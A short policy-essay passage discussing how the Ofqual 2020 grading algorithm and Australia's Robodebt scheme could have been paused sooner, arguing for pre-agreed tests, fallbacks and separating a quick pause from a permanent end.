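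But the reversal was chaotic largely because nobody had planned for one. According to the same review, it was predictable that grades far below teachers' predictions would cause public concern, and there was little human review of individual results before students received them. Ofqual had two months between collecting the schools' grades and publishing the results. With a test and a fallback agreed in advance, ministers could have dropped the algorithm in July, before anyone lost a university place.

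A system that is hard to stop can still be unstable. If the Australian government had suspended Robodebt early, it would have avoided much of the later work of refunding and cancelling debts.

Most of the instability comes from treating a pause and a permanent end as the same decision. A pause should be quick and depend on measured errors, while a permanent end can wait for a vote with several months' notice. People who relied on a favourable result also need protection. England let students keep the higher of their two grades, which was fair to them but pushed grades up further. A care agency could leave existing packages in place until it has reassessed each person, though it would then pay for some care that a better tool would not have awarded.
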